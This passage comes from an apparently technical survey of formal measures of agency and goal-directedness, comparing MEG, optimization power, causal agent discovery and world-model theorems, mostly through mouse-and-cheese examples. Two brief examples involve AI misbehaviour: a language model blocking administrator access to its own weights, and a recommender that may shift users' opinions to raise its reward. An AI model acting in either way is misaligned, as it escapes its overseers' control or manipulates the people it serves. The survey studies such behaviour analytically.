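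Penalizing agents for their planning too would not give copied goals a large penalty. A planner that tries all four moves has to run the copied rule four times, which adds 2 bits. Armstrong and Mindermann also describe a planner that detects a copied rule and runs it only once.

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, state the problem exactly without using description lengths. They pair a goal, defined as making some success event happen at least once, with the environment that the system supposedly believes it is in. They prove that every deterministic policy is the only optimal one for some such pair. In the simplest pair, any departure from the policy permanently rules out success. Their formal companion, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), questions whether behavior can distinguish agents from other systems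 even in principle.

The theorem shows only that a suitable goal always exists, while the classifier's result also depends on how plausible the goal is. McGregor and colleagues concede that their framework has no way to rank goals, and that few real systems are usefully described as believing they must do exactly what they do. Together with Armstrong and Mindermann's result, the theorem means that general simplicity can't provide the ranking, so the observer has to supply it, for example by restricting the goals to four balloons.

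Limits on a system's memory complicate the ranking further. Suppose a driver has to take the second exit but can't remember whether they have already passed the first. Always exiting and never exiting both fail, while exiting with probability 1/2 at each exit succeeds a quarter of the time, which is the best possible. A classifier that assumes perfect memory would count much of this random behavior as error. McGregor and colleagues suspect that such limits may eventually help explain why some attributions are more natural than others.

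### Goals without a given system

Orseau and colleagues assume that somebody has already identified the system and its inputs and outputs. *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models* (Oesterheld, 2015) does not make this assumption. Its ethical aim is to add up how well the world satisfies the preferences of everything in it, without first deciding which things have preferences. The world is modeled as a cellular automaton like the Game of Life, and any finite pattern of cells may have goals.

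For each pattern, Oesterheld asks what somebody who had chosen to put it there would have wanted:

P(goal | pattern) = P(pattern | goal) × P(goal) / P(pattern)

P(pattern | goal) is the probability that a roughly rational chooser with that goal would pick this pattern, and P(goal) is higher for simpler goals. Suppose the chooser has 1,000 patterns to pick from. Only one achieves the first goal, while 500, including that one, achieve a second, equally simple goal. A chooser with the first goal would certainly pick that one pattern, while a chooser with the second would pick it with probability 1/500. The pattern is therefore 500 times as likely to have the first goal as the second. Similarly, entropy would increase with almost any pattern, so Oesterheld would not usually attribute a desire for more entropy to things that increase it.

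Oesterheld's method ranks goals exactly as Yudkowsky's measure of optimization power does when the goals are equally simple and the chooser picks at random among the successful patterns. If all 1,000 patterns are equally likely in the reference distribution, the pattern scores about 10 bits for the first goal and 1 bit for the second on Yudkowsky's measure. The difference of about 9 bits is the base-2 logarithm of the 500-to-1 odds.

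Oesterheld's method has no separate device hypothesis. It should assign patterns without any apparent purpose a utility function that values everything equally. But it would probably assign Filan's bottle cap the goal of keeping water in the bottle, because somebody who wanted that would choose a cap. Oesterheld deliberately treats a thing's purpose as its intention, so the method can't distinguish an agent from a good tool. It is also impossible to compute in full, and it requires a theory of rational choice, which decision theorists still dispute.

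### Reading internal states as beliefs

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, examine the system's internal states instead. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a task in which the agent can't see the true state of the world and must infer it from signals. Biehl and Virgo ask whether an observer can assign a belief to each of a machine's internal states so that two conditions hold. First, when the machine receives a signal and changes state, the new belief must be the one Bayes' rule prescribes. Second, the machine's output must always be the best action given its current belief.

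Biehl and Virgo's example is a machine whose internal state is a number m between 0 and 1. It takes action 1 if m is below 0.1188 and action 2 otherwise. The observer interprets m as the machine's probability that a hidden variable has the value 1 rather than 2. Suppose m is 0, which the observer interprets as certainty that the value is 2. The machine then takes action 1, which makes both values equally likely. Signal 1 then appears with probability 1/5 if the value is 1 and 3/5 if it is 2. If the machine receives this signal, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.25 for the value 1. The machine's own update formula also moves m from 0 to 0.25, so the interpretation is consistent with Bayes' rule at this step. Biehl and Virgo confirm that it is consistent at every other step too.

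The beliefs only have to be consistent, not true, so a mouse that still expects cheese after somebody has removed it can pass the test, although it would score zero on MEG. But the observer has to know how every internal state changes, and the beliefs must follow Bayes' rule exactly. Each interpretation either passes or fails, with no score for how well it explains the system.

A machine may have several consistent interpretations. *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021), on which the 2022 test builds, gives the example of a counter that stores only the difference between the numbers of two kinds of signal. If the signals are heads and tails, an observer can say that the counter is working out whether a coin lands heads one time in four or three times in four. Each head then multiplies the odds of three in four by 3, and each tail divides them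 by 3. But the observer could also choose one time in three and two times in three, in which case each head doubles the odds of two in three and each tail halves them. Nothing in the counter determines which interpretation is right. Every machine also has a trivial interpretation, in which there is nothing to learn.

Beliefs inferred from good decisions can also look strange. McGregor and colleagues imagine a system that needs to succeed at least once and doesn't find out whether its first attempt worked. There is a 0.9 probability that it did, in which case action A would bring a second success. If the first attempt failed, only action B can bring a success. A second success adds nothing, so the best policy is always to choose B, and a system that follows it acts as if it were certain that its first attempt had failed.

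Later work applies the same approach to regulators like Ashby's. Roger Conant and Ashby claimed in 1970 that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system, but their proof covered only some regulators. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a version that covers all deterministic regulators. If a machine and its environment stay within the target forever once they are in some set of joint states, an observer can interpret the machine as having beliefs about the environment that update consistently and imply that the target is being met. For example, a thermostat that is switched on "believes" that the room is at one of the temperatures that can occur while the thermostat is on.

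The theorem also covers a doorstop, whose "belief" is that the door is in an acceptable position and will stay in one. This belief never changes because the doorstop has only one internal state, whereas a detective's beliefs change with every clue. Virgo and colleagues conclude that some models are more trivial than others, but they don't yet have a way to measure this. An observer can therefore attribute beliefs to anything that succeeds in keeping to a target, but the attribution may not be useful.

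### Short behaviors and lucky ones

Kenton and colleagues make two objections to the comparison of agents and devices. The first is that when a system has only a few possible behaviors, describing its goal takes at least as much information as recording its behavior. A mouse's single turn left or right, for example, takes only one bit to record. The classifier does fail in this case, because both mixtures give the turn a probability of 1/2, so the odds stay even.

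Repeated trials help distinguish an agent from some devices but not others. Suppose cheese appears equally often on each side, the mouse always goes to it, and cheese is the only candidate goal. If the device mixture has to learn separately what the mouse does when the cheese is on the left and when it is on the right, the odds in favor of an agent are 3.3 to 1 after ten trials and 26 to 1 after a hundred. If the devices instead include the reflex "turn toward the smell", with the same allowance for errors, the odds stay at 1 to 1 no matter how many trials the observer watches. The objection therefore also applies to longer records when the environment is so simple that a reflex and a goal take the same number of words to state.

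The second objection is that the method considers only what a system actually does, so it may mistake a coincidental fit for agency. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a rock that happens to block a pipe. This example seems weak against a method that also considers device explanations, because "it stays where it is" predicts the rock's behavior perfectly and is at least as short as any description of a goal.

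The objection is stronger for complicated behavior. The method would also give odds of 940 to 1 that a recording of the moves that led straight to the balloon is an agent. An experimenter could lower those odds by moving the balloon, playing the recording again and adding the second run to the data. Bayes' rule allows this, but the method doesn't specify which changes to try.

Some of the disagreement is about what should count as an agent. AlphaGo's policy network stops learning after training, so it would keep playing the same way if someone changed the rules so that the usual winner lost. Orseau and colleagues would still call it an agent, because "it wants to win" predicts its moves well. Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, such a network is generally not an agent by itself, but the training process that produced it is, because training under the new rules would have produced a different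 policy.

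## Finding agents by changing what their actions do

Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world in another way. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit fits this definition, because it would pick a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock blocking a pipe does not, even if it stops the water as well as a plug, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. To test a system, an experimenter changes what its actions lead to, lets it find out, and checks whether its policy changes. MEG and the comparison with devices instead score behavior in the situations a system actually meets.

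### The experiments on the icy floor

The worked example is the mouse on ice. The mouse reaches the side it chose with probability 0.75, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Three *object-level variables* describe a single trial: the mouse's choice, its position afterward, and whether it gets the cheese. Each has a *mechanism variable*, which determines how the object-level variable depends on its causes. The mechanism of the choice is the mouse's policy, the mechanism of the position is the probability of slipping, and the mechanism of getting the cheese is the probability that the cheese is on the right.

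An experimenter can intervene on either kind of variable. Lifting the mouse to the left-hand square after it has chosen is an object-level intervention, which affects one trial and gives the mouse no chance to prepare. Changing the ice on every trial is a *mechanism intervention*, because the mouse can learn about the change from earlier trials and adjust. To measure the policy, the experimenter waits until the mouse has stopped learning and records many trials.

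For each pair of variables, the procedure holds the other four fixed, changes one of the pair and checks whether the other responds. If it does, the diagram gets an arrow from the changed variable to the one that responded. Most of the arrows are unsurprising. The choice affects the position, the position affects whether the mouse eats, and each mechanism affects its own variable. The informative arrows run from one mechanism to another. The table shows how four different mice would turn as the experimenter moves the cheese and changes the ice.

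| Cheese mostly on the | Ice mostly | Chance of cheese if the mouse turns right | Seeks cheese | Likes the right-hand square | Follows the smell | Turns right by habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | obeys | 0.70 | right | right | right | right |
| left | obeys | 0.30 | left | right | left | right |
| right | reverses | 0.30 | left | left | right | right |
| left | reverses | 0.70 | right | left | left | right |

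The cheese-seeker's policy responds to both changes, so arrows run to it from both mechanisms. The second mouse responds only to the ice, the third only to the cheese, and the fourth to neither.

### Final and instrumental aims

The cheese-seeker cares about the ice only because where it ends up determines whether it eats. Two experiments separate instrumental aims like this from final ones. In the first, the experimenter cuts a variable, here the mouse's position, off from everything it affects. If the mouse gets cheese half the time wherever it ends up, the cheese-seeker no longer has a reason to respond to the ice, but the mouse that likes the right-hand square still does. In the second, the experimenter cuts the choice off from its effects by putting the mouse on a random side whatever it chose. A mouse that adapts its policy to get something should then stop responding to the ice, because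 its policy no longer affects what it gets.

Kenton and colleagues call an arrow *terminal* if it remains after the first cut and is gone after the second. A terminal arrow runs from the mechanism of a utility to the mechanism of a decision. For the cheese-seeker, the arrow from the cheese is terminal and the arrow from the ice is not. The choice is therefore a decision, getting the cheese is its utility, and the position is neither. For the second mouse, the position is the utility.

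The smell-follower keeps turning toward the smell even when turning is useless. It fails the second test, so it isn't an agent, even though moving the cheese did change its behavior. But the test is strict, and a real mouse that wants cheese might fail it too, because it might keep turning toward the cheese when turning makes no difference but does it no harm.

The method can correct a mistaken safety analysis. Suppose a recommendation system's reward depends on the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of on actual clicks. An earlier analysis concluded that such a system has no incentive to change its users' opinions. But if engineers fit the model to past clicks, a change in how recommendations affect opinions will change the model, which will then change the system's policy. The adaptation test therefore implies that the system may be influencing opinions in a goal-directed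 way.

### What the correctness theorem assumes

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the true diagram of decisions and utilities under five assumptions. Agents must choose the best policy after every combination of mechanism interventions, so they must learn about all of these interventions. When several policies are equally good, an agent must always pick the same one, which excludes the mouse that keeps turning for no reason. The experimenter must be able to impose any deterministic relation between a variable and its causes. Only decisions may have terminal arrows into their mechanisms. Each agent's decisions and utilities must form one connected group, separate from those of every other agent.

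The proof relies heavily on the assumption about terminal arrows, which amounts to saying that only agents respond in the way the test detects. That is close to the definition of an agent itself. The theorem therefore shows that the procedure agrees with game-theoretic models of agents, but it can't show that everything that passes the test is an agent. Under weaker conditions, the procedure still finds the decisions but may also mislabel other variables as decisions.

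The assumption about separate groups fails in some ordinary situations. If a robot assists a human and both care about the same outcome, the procedure assigns all their decisions to a single agent. It also misses an agent whose choice affects only another agent's payoff. Such an agent may still gain by adopting a policy that the other agent adapts to, as people do when they make credible promises.

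### Thermostats and frozen policies

Suppose someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, so by this definition the thermostat is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. In reinforcement learning, a program adjusts a policy to earn more reward. Most of the resulting policies, including AlphaGo's policy network, are not agents by this definition either, but the training process that produces them is.

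Kenton and colleagues admit that this may seem inconvenient, but they consider it an important insight that simple agents derive much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. Looking at how a thing was created also resolves cases that results alone could not. A bottle cap, unlike a stone that happens to fit the neck, was made by a process that would have produced a wider cap for a wider bottle. The definition also gives a sensible answer about Filan's liver, because evolution would have produced a different liver if livers affected reproduction differently, but not if they affected bank balances differently.

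This test is less useful for deciding whether to switch a system on. The target-seeking torpedo in the 1943 essay would steer away from its target if someone reversed its rudder, so the test doesn't count it as an agent on its own. But with a working rudder, it still sinks ships. Knowing that its factory can adapt doesn't help predict where the torpedo will go.

A model with fixed weights can still change its response. Kenton and colleagues note that humans are easy to test because an experimenter can tell them what has changed. The same should work for a trained language model. If told that the heater now cools, it may switch the heater on when the room is hot, without retraining.

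Whether a variable is classified as a decision or a utility also depends on which other variables the modeler includes. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer made from it, and the correctness of its readings. With all three in the diagram, the blueprint is a decision and correctness is its utility. Omitting only the blueprint makes the thermometer the decision, while omitting only correctness makes the thermometer the utility. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that agency in general depends on the modeler's choices, since one must always choose where a system's boundary lies and what counts as meaningfully pursuing a goal.

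A coarser description may even contain an agent that a finer one lacks. In *actor-critic* learning, a critic predicts the reward for each action and an actor picks the action with the highest prediction. The procedure finds two agents, an actor whose goal is high predictions and a critic whose goal is accurate ones. Neither has reward as its goal, though the system as a whole clearly pursues it. Kenton and colleagues suggested, without proof, that a diagram with a single reward-seeking agent was also accurate. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) proved this for one-step tasks in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. They also found that if none of the parts adapts to anything, then under certain restrictions on how the coarse description relates to the fine one, the whole can't be an agent except in the trivial sense of maximizing a constant utility function.

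### The dispute between MEG and the causal method

MacDermott and colleagues were inspired by this method and designed MEG partly to avoid its problems. Their main complaint is that nobody has defined what makes a variable a mechanism. In their example, where the mouse can see the cheese, the procedure finds no agent in an ordinary causal diagram, which has no mechanism variables. If the modeler redraws the diagram with mechanism variables, the procedure finds an agent, although nothing about the mouse has changed.

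Kenton and colleagues offer a partial answer by considering repeated trials. They treat a mechanism as whatever stays the same from trial to trial, so that the mouse can learn about it. This works for a mouse that an experimenter puts back in the same maze a thousand times, but it gives less guidance about a system that acts only once.

Another complaint is that the procedure gives only a yes-or-no verdict. A mouse that turns right on 90 percent of trials before the cheese moves and 89 percent afterward has responded, so it passes just as a mouse that switches completely does. MacDermott and colleagues also consider the procedure theoretical, whereas they have run their own algorithms on gridworlds. The experimenter has to set every mechanism, including the mouse's policy, and would strictly need infinitely many trials to measure the effect. Finally, the procedure can find only aims already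 among the diagram's variables, whereas MEG adds a hypothesized utility function to the diagram.

MEG's main weakness is that it offers no guarantee beyond the situations observed. On the original ice, the mouse that turns right by habit scores 0.69 nats for getting cheese, the same as the cheese-seeker. As a remedy, MacDermott and colleagues suggest computing MEG under altered conditions, but they leave the details to future work.

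The two environments have to be scored together, with the same rationality parameter β. If they were scored separately, the habitual mouse would get a full score after the cheese moves to the left, because it turns away from the cheese every time and MEG also counts consistent avoidance. If the two environments are equally common and the model's predictions depend on which one the mouse is in, no value of β predicts the habitual mouse's constant right turns better than chance. The habitual mouse then scores zero, while the cheese-seeker still scores 0.69. A mouse that picks the better side 80 percent of the time in both environments gets an intermediate score of 0.19.

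This combined score still depends on which environments the experimenter includes. The smell-follower scores 0.69 when only the cheese moves, and zero when the experimenter adds the two kinds of reversed ice.

Jørgensen and colleagues tried something similar on a simulation of five countries whose 1,000 citizens vote on how much to pollute. They changed the citizens' preferences and tested whether treating each country as one agent predicted the new pollution levels better than assuming they would stay the same. Treating countries as agents reduced the error by 89 percent under median voting and by 95 percent under a scheme that charges voters for the costs their votes impose on others. It increased the error by 9 percent when a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country. The simulation is simple, but it shows that one can measure degrees of agency under interventions.

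### What adaptive agents have to know

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts the definition of Kenton and colleagues under the name "functional agency" and adds that such a system needs a model of how its actions lead to outcomes. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, had already proved a version of this for systems that adapt very well. Their system receives a description of how its environment has changed, then makes a single decision and must do well without retraining. If its policy is optimal after every change in a broad class, then except in finely tuned environments, one can reconstruct the causal structure and probabilities of everything that influences its utility from its policies alone.

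The proof relies on finding the point at which the system's choice changes. Suppose there is no ice, so the mouse always reaches the side it chooses, and the experimenter tells it that on some fraction m of trials the cheese will go to the left regardless. The cheese is then on the right with probability 0.9 × (1 − m). A mouse that knows this should switch from right to left when m passes 4/9, where that probability falls to one half. An observer who sees the switch at 4/9 can calculate the original probability as 0.5 ÷ (5/9) = 0.9. If the cheese's position depends on which keeper is on duty, the experimenter can put the same keeper on every shift and repeat the procedure to learn how that keeper places the cheese. The forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* describes the general idea as an induction in which the system must know what affects its utility, then what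 affects those causes, and so on upstream.

An observer who studies an imperfect system will infer an imperfect causal model. For example, a mouse that switches at m = 0.40 never does more than 8 percentage points worse than the best choice, but the observer will estimate the probability as 0.83. Richens and Everitt prove that for small shortfalls the error in the observer's model grows in proportion to the shortfall, and that the observer may miss weak causal links. They also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find nearly optimal policies.

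The system has "learned" a causal model only in the sense that its policies contain the same information as one. A long enough lookup table would also contain that information, so the theorem does not show that the system consults a model when it decides. The theorem also requires far more of a system than the test of Kenton and colleagues does. A mouse can pass their test by responding to one change in the cheese's position, while knowing nothing about the keepers. Richens and Everitt use the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received some treatment, and who must make good decisions there without experimenting. Few systems could do that for every possible treatment.

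The original theorem covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, so it excludes the icy floor example, where the decision affects the mouse's position. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) removes this restriction and identifies conditions under which one robust agent's policies are enough to find optimal policies for other agents in the same environment. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) makes adaptation part of the definition of an agent by defining an agent as a map from changes in the environment to policies, instead of as a single policy.

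A related theorem concerns new goals in an unchanged environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider a system that can pursue goals with up to n successive parts and always succeeds with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. Its policy then determines the probability P of each transition in the environment to within

√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

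The method offers the system a choice between two incompatible goals. For example, the mouse might have to choose between slipping at most k times in its next 100 steps and slipping more than k times. A capable mouse will switch to the first option when k is around 25, from which we can infer that it slips about a quarter of the time. With P = 0.75, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the estimate is accurate to within 0.065. If the system handles only goals about its next step, we can't infer anything about these probabilities from its policy.

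In experiments with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered accurate models even from agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as the agents did well on average. The researchers also show that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals. If two features of the environment always change together, a system can plan for any goal without knowing which one causes the other, but it needs to know this once someone interferes with one of them.

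In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) proved that good average performance is enough, even for policies that act partly at random, and extended the approach to systems that can't observe everything. Such behavior can show that the mouse slips a quarter of the time whichever way it turns, but not whether a mouse that turned right and slipped would also have slipped if it had turned left. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) considers agents that aren't told which environment they are in, so any knowledge of it must be in their memory of what has happened to them so far.

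All these reconstructions of a world model assume that the observer knows the goal. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers the goal from behavior in a known environment, and Richens and colleagues note that it can identify the goal fully only from behavior in several environments. The example of the mouse without ice shows why changing the environment helps. A single turn to the right is consistent with both wanting cheese and hating it, depending on where the mouse expects the cheese. But if the experimenter announces that more and more of the cheese will go to the left, only the mouse that wants cheese will start turning left.

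## Where the two kinds of score agree and where they reverse

MEG scores a policy and Yudkowsky's optimization power scores a result, but both are logarithms of probabilities, so we can compute both for the same system and compare them. They are equal in one simple case. In other cases they rank two systems in opposite orders, sometimes because the scores use different conventions and sometimes because the systems differ in two respects. All scores here are in bits, so the mouse that always goes to the cheese has a MEG of 1 bit instead of 0.69 nats.

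### A case of exact agreement

Suppose a system chooses among n actions, each with one known outcome, and always picks one of the k actions that tie for best. The reference distribution is the distribution of outcomes from picking an action at random.

A random pick does as well as the system with probability k/n, so the optimization power is −log(k/n), or log(n/k).

For MEG, MacDermott and colleagues show that the most random policy with the highest attainable expected utility picks evenly among the k best actions. This model gives the system's action a probability of 1/k, while a uniform guess over all n actions gives it 1/n, so the gain is log(1/k) − log(1/n) = log(n/k). No other model in the family predicts better, because each one gives the k equally good actions equal probabilities, and none of these can exceed 1/k. MEG is therefore log(n/k), and the two scores are the same.

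How the system chooses among equally good actions doesn't affect either score. A mouse that can move in four directions, two of which lead to the cheese, scores 1 bit on both measures. As more actions become equally good, both scores fall, much as known-utility MEG fell in CliffWorld when the goal grew wider.

If the system faces different situations, the argument applies to each one separately. In *The ground of optimization*, Flint's 2020 essay on optimizing systems, a robot gets a ball to the bottom of a valley. Suppose a barrier blocks the ball on one day in ten, and the robot can lift the ball or wait. On ordinary days both actions work, so both scores are zero. On barrier days only lifting works, so both scores are 1 bit, and the average is 0.1 bits on either measure. An observer who pools all the days would calculate an optimization power of only 0.07 bits for a robot that always succeeds,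 because a robot that acted at random would succeed on 95 percent of days.

The two scores stop agreeing when outcomes are uncertain. On the icy floor of the first example, the mouse that always turns right has a MEG of 1 bit. Its optimization power, measured against a random turn, is 1 bit when it gets the cheese and 0 when it misses. It gets the cheese on 70 percent of trials, so its optimization power averages 0.7 bits.

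The two scores also differ when the system isn't optimal. If eight actions have utilities of 0 to 7, a system that always picks the second best has an optimization power of 2 bits but a MEG of about 1 bit. MEG uses a model of an imperfect optimizer with the same expected utility as the system. That model picks the best action about half the time and the second best about a quarter of the time, so it predicts this system rather poorly.

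### Five mice

In the next example, there is no ice, the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, and the mouse can see it. The reference is a mouse that turns at random.

| Policy | MEG | Average optimization power | Signed MEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Goes to it with probability 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.8 | 0.28 |
| Tosses a coin | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Always goes away from it | 1 | 0 | −1 |
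| Always goes left | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The mouse that tosses a coin eats half the time, and each meal scores 1 bit of optimization power, so it averages 0.5 bits. MEG gives this mouse 0 because MEG subtracts what luck alone would have achieved, which optimization power doesn't do. The mouse that always goes left eats equally often and gets the same two scores. Its behavior is perfectly predictable, but assuming that it wants cheese doesn't help predict it.

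For the mouse that succeeds 80 percent of the time, the average optimization power is the success rate, 0.8. MEG is 1 bit minus the entropy of the mouse's choice, which is 0.72 bits, so MEG is 0.28 bits. MEG falls proportionally much faster as the success rate approaches chance. At a success rate of 60 percent, MEG is only 0.03 bits, while optimization power is 0.6. Both scores are still higher for the more successful mouse.

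The only reversal in the table is the mouse that avoids the cheese, which ties with the best mouse on MEG but ranks last on optimization power. MacDermott and colleagues see some sense in the MEG result, since MEG is meant to measure how unlikely it is that a policy's performance is an accident, and always missing the cheese by accident would be as surprising as always reaching it by accident. They also offer a signed version of MEG, which is negative when a policy does worse than random action. Signed MEG and optimization power rank all five mice in the same order. One could instead keep MEG unsigned and rank missing the cheese as the better outcome, which gives the mouse that avoids it an optimization power of 1 bit.

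This agreement holds for every policy in a task with only two outcomes. In MEG's model, the log probability of an action is β times its expected utility, minus a term that is the same for all actions in that situation. The average of this log probability over the system's actions depends on the policy only through the policy's expected utility. With two outcomes, that expected utility depends only on the success rate. Signed MEG and average optimization power both rise with the success rate.

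With three outcomes the order can reverse again, because optimization power uses only the ranking of the outcomes. In the earlier example with utilities of 0, 3 and 4, a policy that always reaches the middle outcome has an optimization power of 0.58 bits, and one that splits evenly between the best and worst outcomes has 0.79 bits. If one action leads to each outcome, signed MEG is 0.12 for the first policy and −0.03 for the second. The second value is negative because that policy has a lower expected utility than random action.

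Garrabrant's measure, the smallest change to the default distribution that would do as well, takes utilities into account and doesn't have this problem. It equals MEG for any policy that does better than chance if each action has a deterministic outcome, the default is random action, and the change is measured as the divergence of the new distribution from the default rather than the reverse. For the mouse that succeeds 80 percent of the time, moving the probability of cheese from 0.5 to 0.8 is a change of 0.28 bits. A measure of behavior and a measure of results can therefore be equal, provided that nothing random happens between the choice and the result.

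### A switch and a lamp

Larger reversals appear when the two systems face different tasks. Suppose a machine has a million possible states, all equally likely if nobody touches it, and a person wants one of them. A two-position switch controls the machine, and only one position produces the wanted state. If the person always chooses that position, their MEG is 1 bit, the most a choice between two actions allows. But the result had a probability of one in a million, so its optimization power is 19.9 bits.

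Suppose an operator keeps a lamp lit by making twenty two-way choices, all of which have to be right. Half of the lamp's possible states are lit, so if every state is equally likely beforehand, a lit lamp scores only 1 bit on the outcome-based measure. The operator's MEG is 20 bits, because only one of about a million combinations of choices works and the operator always picks it.

The lamp operator thus scores far higher than the person at the switch on MEG but lower on optimization power. Both people do as well as possible, so changing the sign of a score makes no difference.

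Changing the reference distribution makes the outcome-based scores equal the MEG scores, as the proof implies. If somebody sets the switch at random, the wanted state comes up half the time, so the result scores 1 bit. If somebody makes the twenty choices at random, the lamp stays lit about one time in a million, so the result scores 20 bits. Yudkowsky's score for plans, from *Measuring Optimization Power*, gives the same numbers.

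Comparing the two references shows where the bits come from. For the switch, choosing the right position accounts for 1 bit and the wiring for the other 18.9, because even a random setting reaches the rare state half the time. For the lamp, the operator contributes 20 bits and the controls take away 19, because they make a lit lamp much rarer than it would be without them. In Yudkowsky's essay, a similar switch determines whether the world is saved or destroyed, and forcing it into the right position still removes only one bit of uncertainty from the switch.

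A finer record of actions raises both scores together. Rajcic and Søgaard use the example of a language model that blocks administrator access to its own weights. If the record shows only whether the model blocked access, neither score can exceed 1 bit with random action as the reference. If the record shows each character of a ten-character command, and there are 64 possible characters and only one working command, both scores are 60 bits. The two measures agree only if the observer uses the same list of actions for both.

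Combining scores across mazes can also reverse the ranking. Suppose one mouse finds the cheese 80 percent of the time in each of two mazes, while another always finds it in the first maze and 55 percent of the time in the second. Total optimization power is 1.6 bits for the first mouse and 1.55 for the second. If we compute MEG separately in each maze and add the results, the order reverses, with 0.56 bits for the first mouse and 1.01 for the second. If we instead fit one value of β to both mazes, the first mouse still scores 0.56 but the second scores only 0.46, so both measures rank the first mouse higher.

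### Luck, slopes and bad ice

A lottery that draws six numbers from 49 has about 14 million possible tickets, so a winning pick scores 23.7 bits of optimization. But nobody knows the winning numbers when they buy a ticket, so every ticket has the same expected utility. Wanting to win therefore doesn't help predict which numbers a person will pick, and MEG for that choice is zero.

If we average over all possible draws, as *Towards Measures of Optimisation* does for policies, the birthday ticket and every other ticket score about 1.7 millionths of a bit, whether they won or lost.

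A lucky lottery winner and a cheat who knew the numbers beforehand both score 23.7 bits for winning, but only the cheat also has an average score and a MEG of 23.7 bits. A single winning ticket doesn't show whether the buyer was lucky or cheated, so an observer who wrongly assumed that the lucky winner had seen the numbers would calculate a MEG of 23.7 bits for them as well. Luck can therefore mislead someone using either kind of measure if they have observed only one event.

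Suppose a ball rolling into a valley could come to rest on any of a thousand equal patches of ground, and it always ends up on the lowest one. Its optimization power is about 10 bits, and it is also an optimizing system by Flint's definition. But the ball makes no decisions, so MEG can't be applied to it.

MacDermott and colleagues let an observer try out any variable as a decision, so the ball's direction can count as one. If the bottom is equally likely to be to the left or the right, a ball that always rolls toward it has a MEG of 1 bit. It is hard to reject this result on the grounds that the ball merely obeys physical laws. Yudkowsky pointed out in the discussion of his essay that a program can now play perfect checkers as deterministically as water runs downhill. If that disqualified the program, playing checkers would take no optimization. A better reason to reject the result is that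 "it rolls downhill" predicts the ball's motion as well as any goal does, but this reason comes from the comparison of agents with devices, which MEG doesn't use.

The opposite case is a neural network that identifies faces in photographs, which Flint gives as an example of an AI system that is not an optimizing system. Suppose it has to choose among a thousand equally likely people and is always right. Its MEG for correct identification is 10 bits, and so is its optimization power if the reference is a random answer. But the network computes its answer in a single pass, and if somebody changes a number halfway through, no later step corrects the answer. It therefore scores poorly on robustness, unlike the ball, which scores well on it without choosing anything.

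Flint regards goal-directed agents as a subset of optimizing systems. The mouse on very bad ice doesn't fit this classification if MEG is the test of goal-directedness. If it always chooses the better turn, its MEG is the full 1 bit, even though it goes the way it chose on only 50.1 percent of trials and its average optimization power is 0.50 bits. The mouse that succeeds 80 percent of the time on firm ground has a MEG of 0.28 bits and an average optimization power of 0.8 bits. The mouse on ice therefore scores higher on MEG but lower on optimization power.

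### Which reversals are conventional

A reversal is a matter of convention if making the same choices for both measures removes it, while one measure still scores the policy and the other scores the results. If the reversal remains, the measures depend on different facts about the systems.

| Reversal | What removes it | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse that avoids the cheese | Signing MEG, or reversing the ranking of outcomes | Convention: sign |
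| Switch and lamp | Using random action as the reference for both | Convention: reference distribution |
| Three outcomes worth 0, 3 and 4 | Scoring results by utility instead of rank | Convention: units |
| Two mice in two mazes | Fitting one β to both mazes | Convention: units |
| Lottery winner | Nothing, if one scores the single draw | Real: an event or a policy |
| Mouse on bad ice and unreliable mouse on firm ground | Nothing | Real: choosing well or getting results |
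| Ball and face classifier | Nothing, if one scores robustness | Real: recovering from disturbance or choosing |

MEG's baseline is a uniform guess over actions, so for the switch and the lamp it measures only what the person contributes. Scoring the result against all the states of an untouched machine measures what the person and the wiring achieve together. Both scores can be correct, and they no longer conflict once the two measures have the same baseline. The switch and the lamp may still seem to be in the wrong half of the table, since somebody might reasonably care more that the switch brings about a one-in-a-million state than how many positions it has. The broader baseline is a good choice in some cases because MEG can't show how much the wiring adds.

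The reversal between the two mice doesn't depend much on the formulas, although a different choice of variables could change any number in the table. Rajcic and Søgaard, who deny that any such score is objective, might object that every entry is conventional, but anybody can count the mice's choices and meals. One mouse picks the better side on every trial and eats on about half of them. The other picks the better side on 80 percent of trials and eats on 80 percent. Any measure that rises with the frequency of good choices will rank the first mouse higher, and any measure that rises with the frequency of meals will rank the second higher.

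The lottery case depends on a similar difference, between what happened once and what the same policy would usually bring about. The difference is real, but it isn't specific to goals and optimization, since averaging optimization power over many draws gives the winner a score similar to everyone else's. The ball is the least certain case, because it would have a high MEG if its direction counted as a decision. Only the face classifier clearly shows that choosing well and recovering from disturbance don't always go together.

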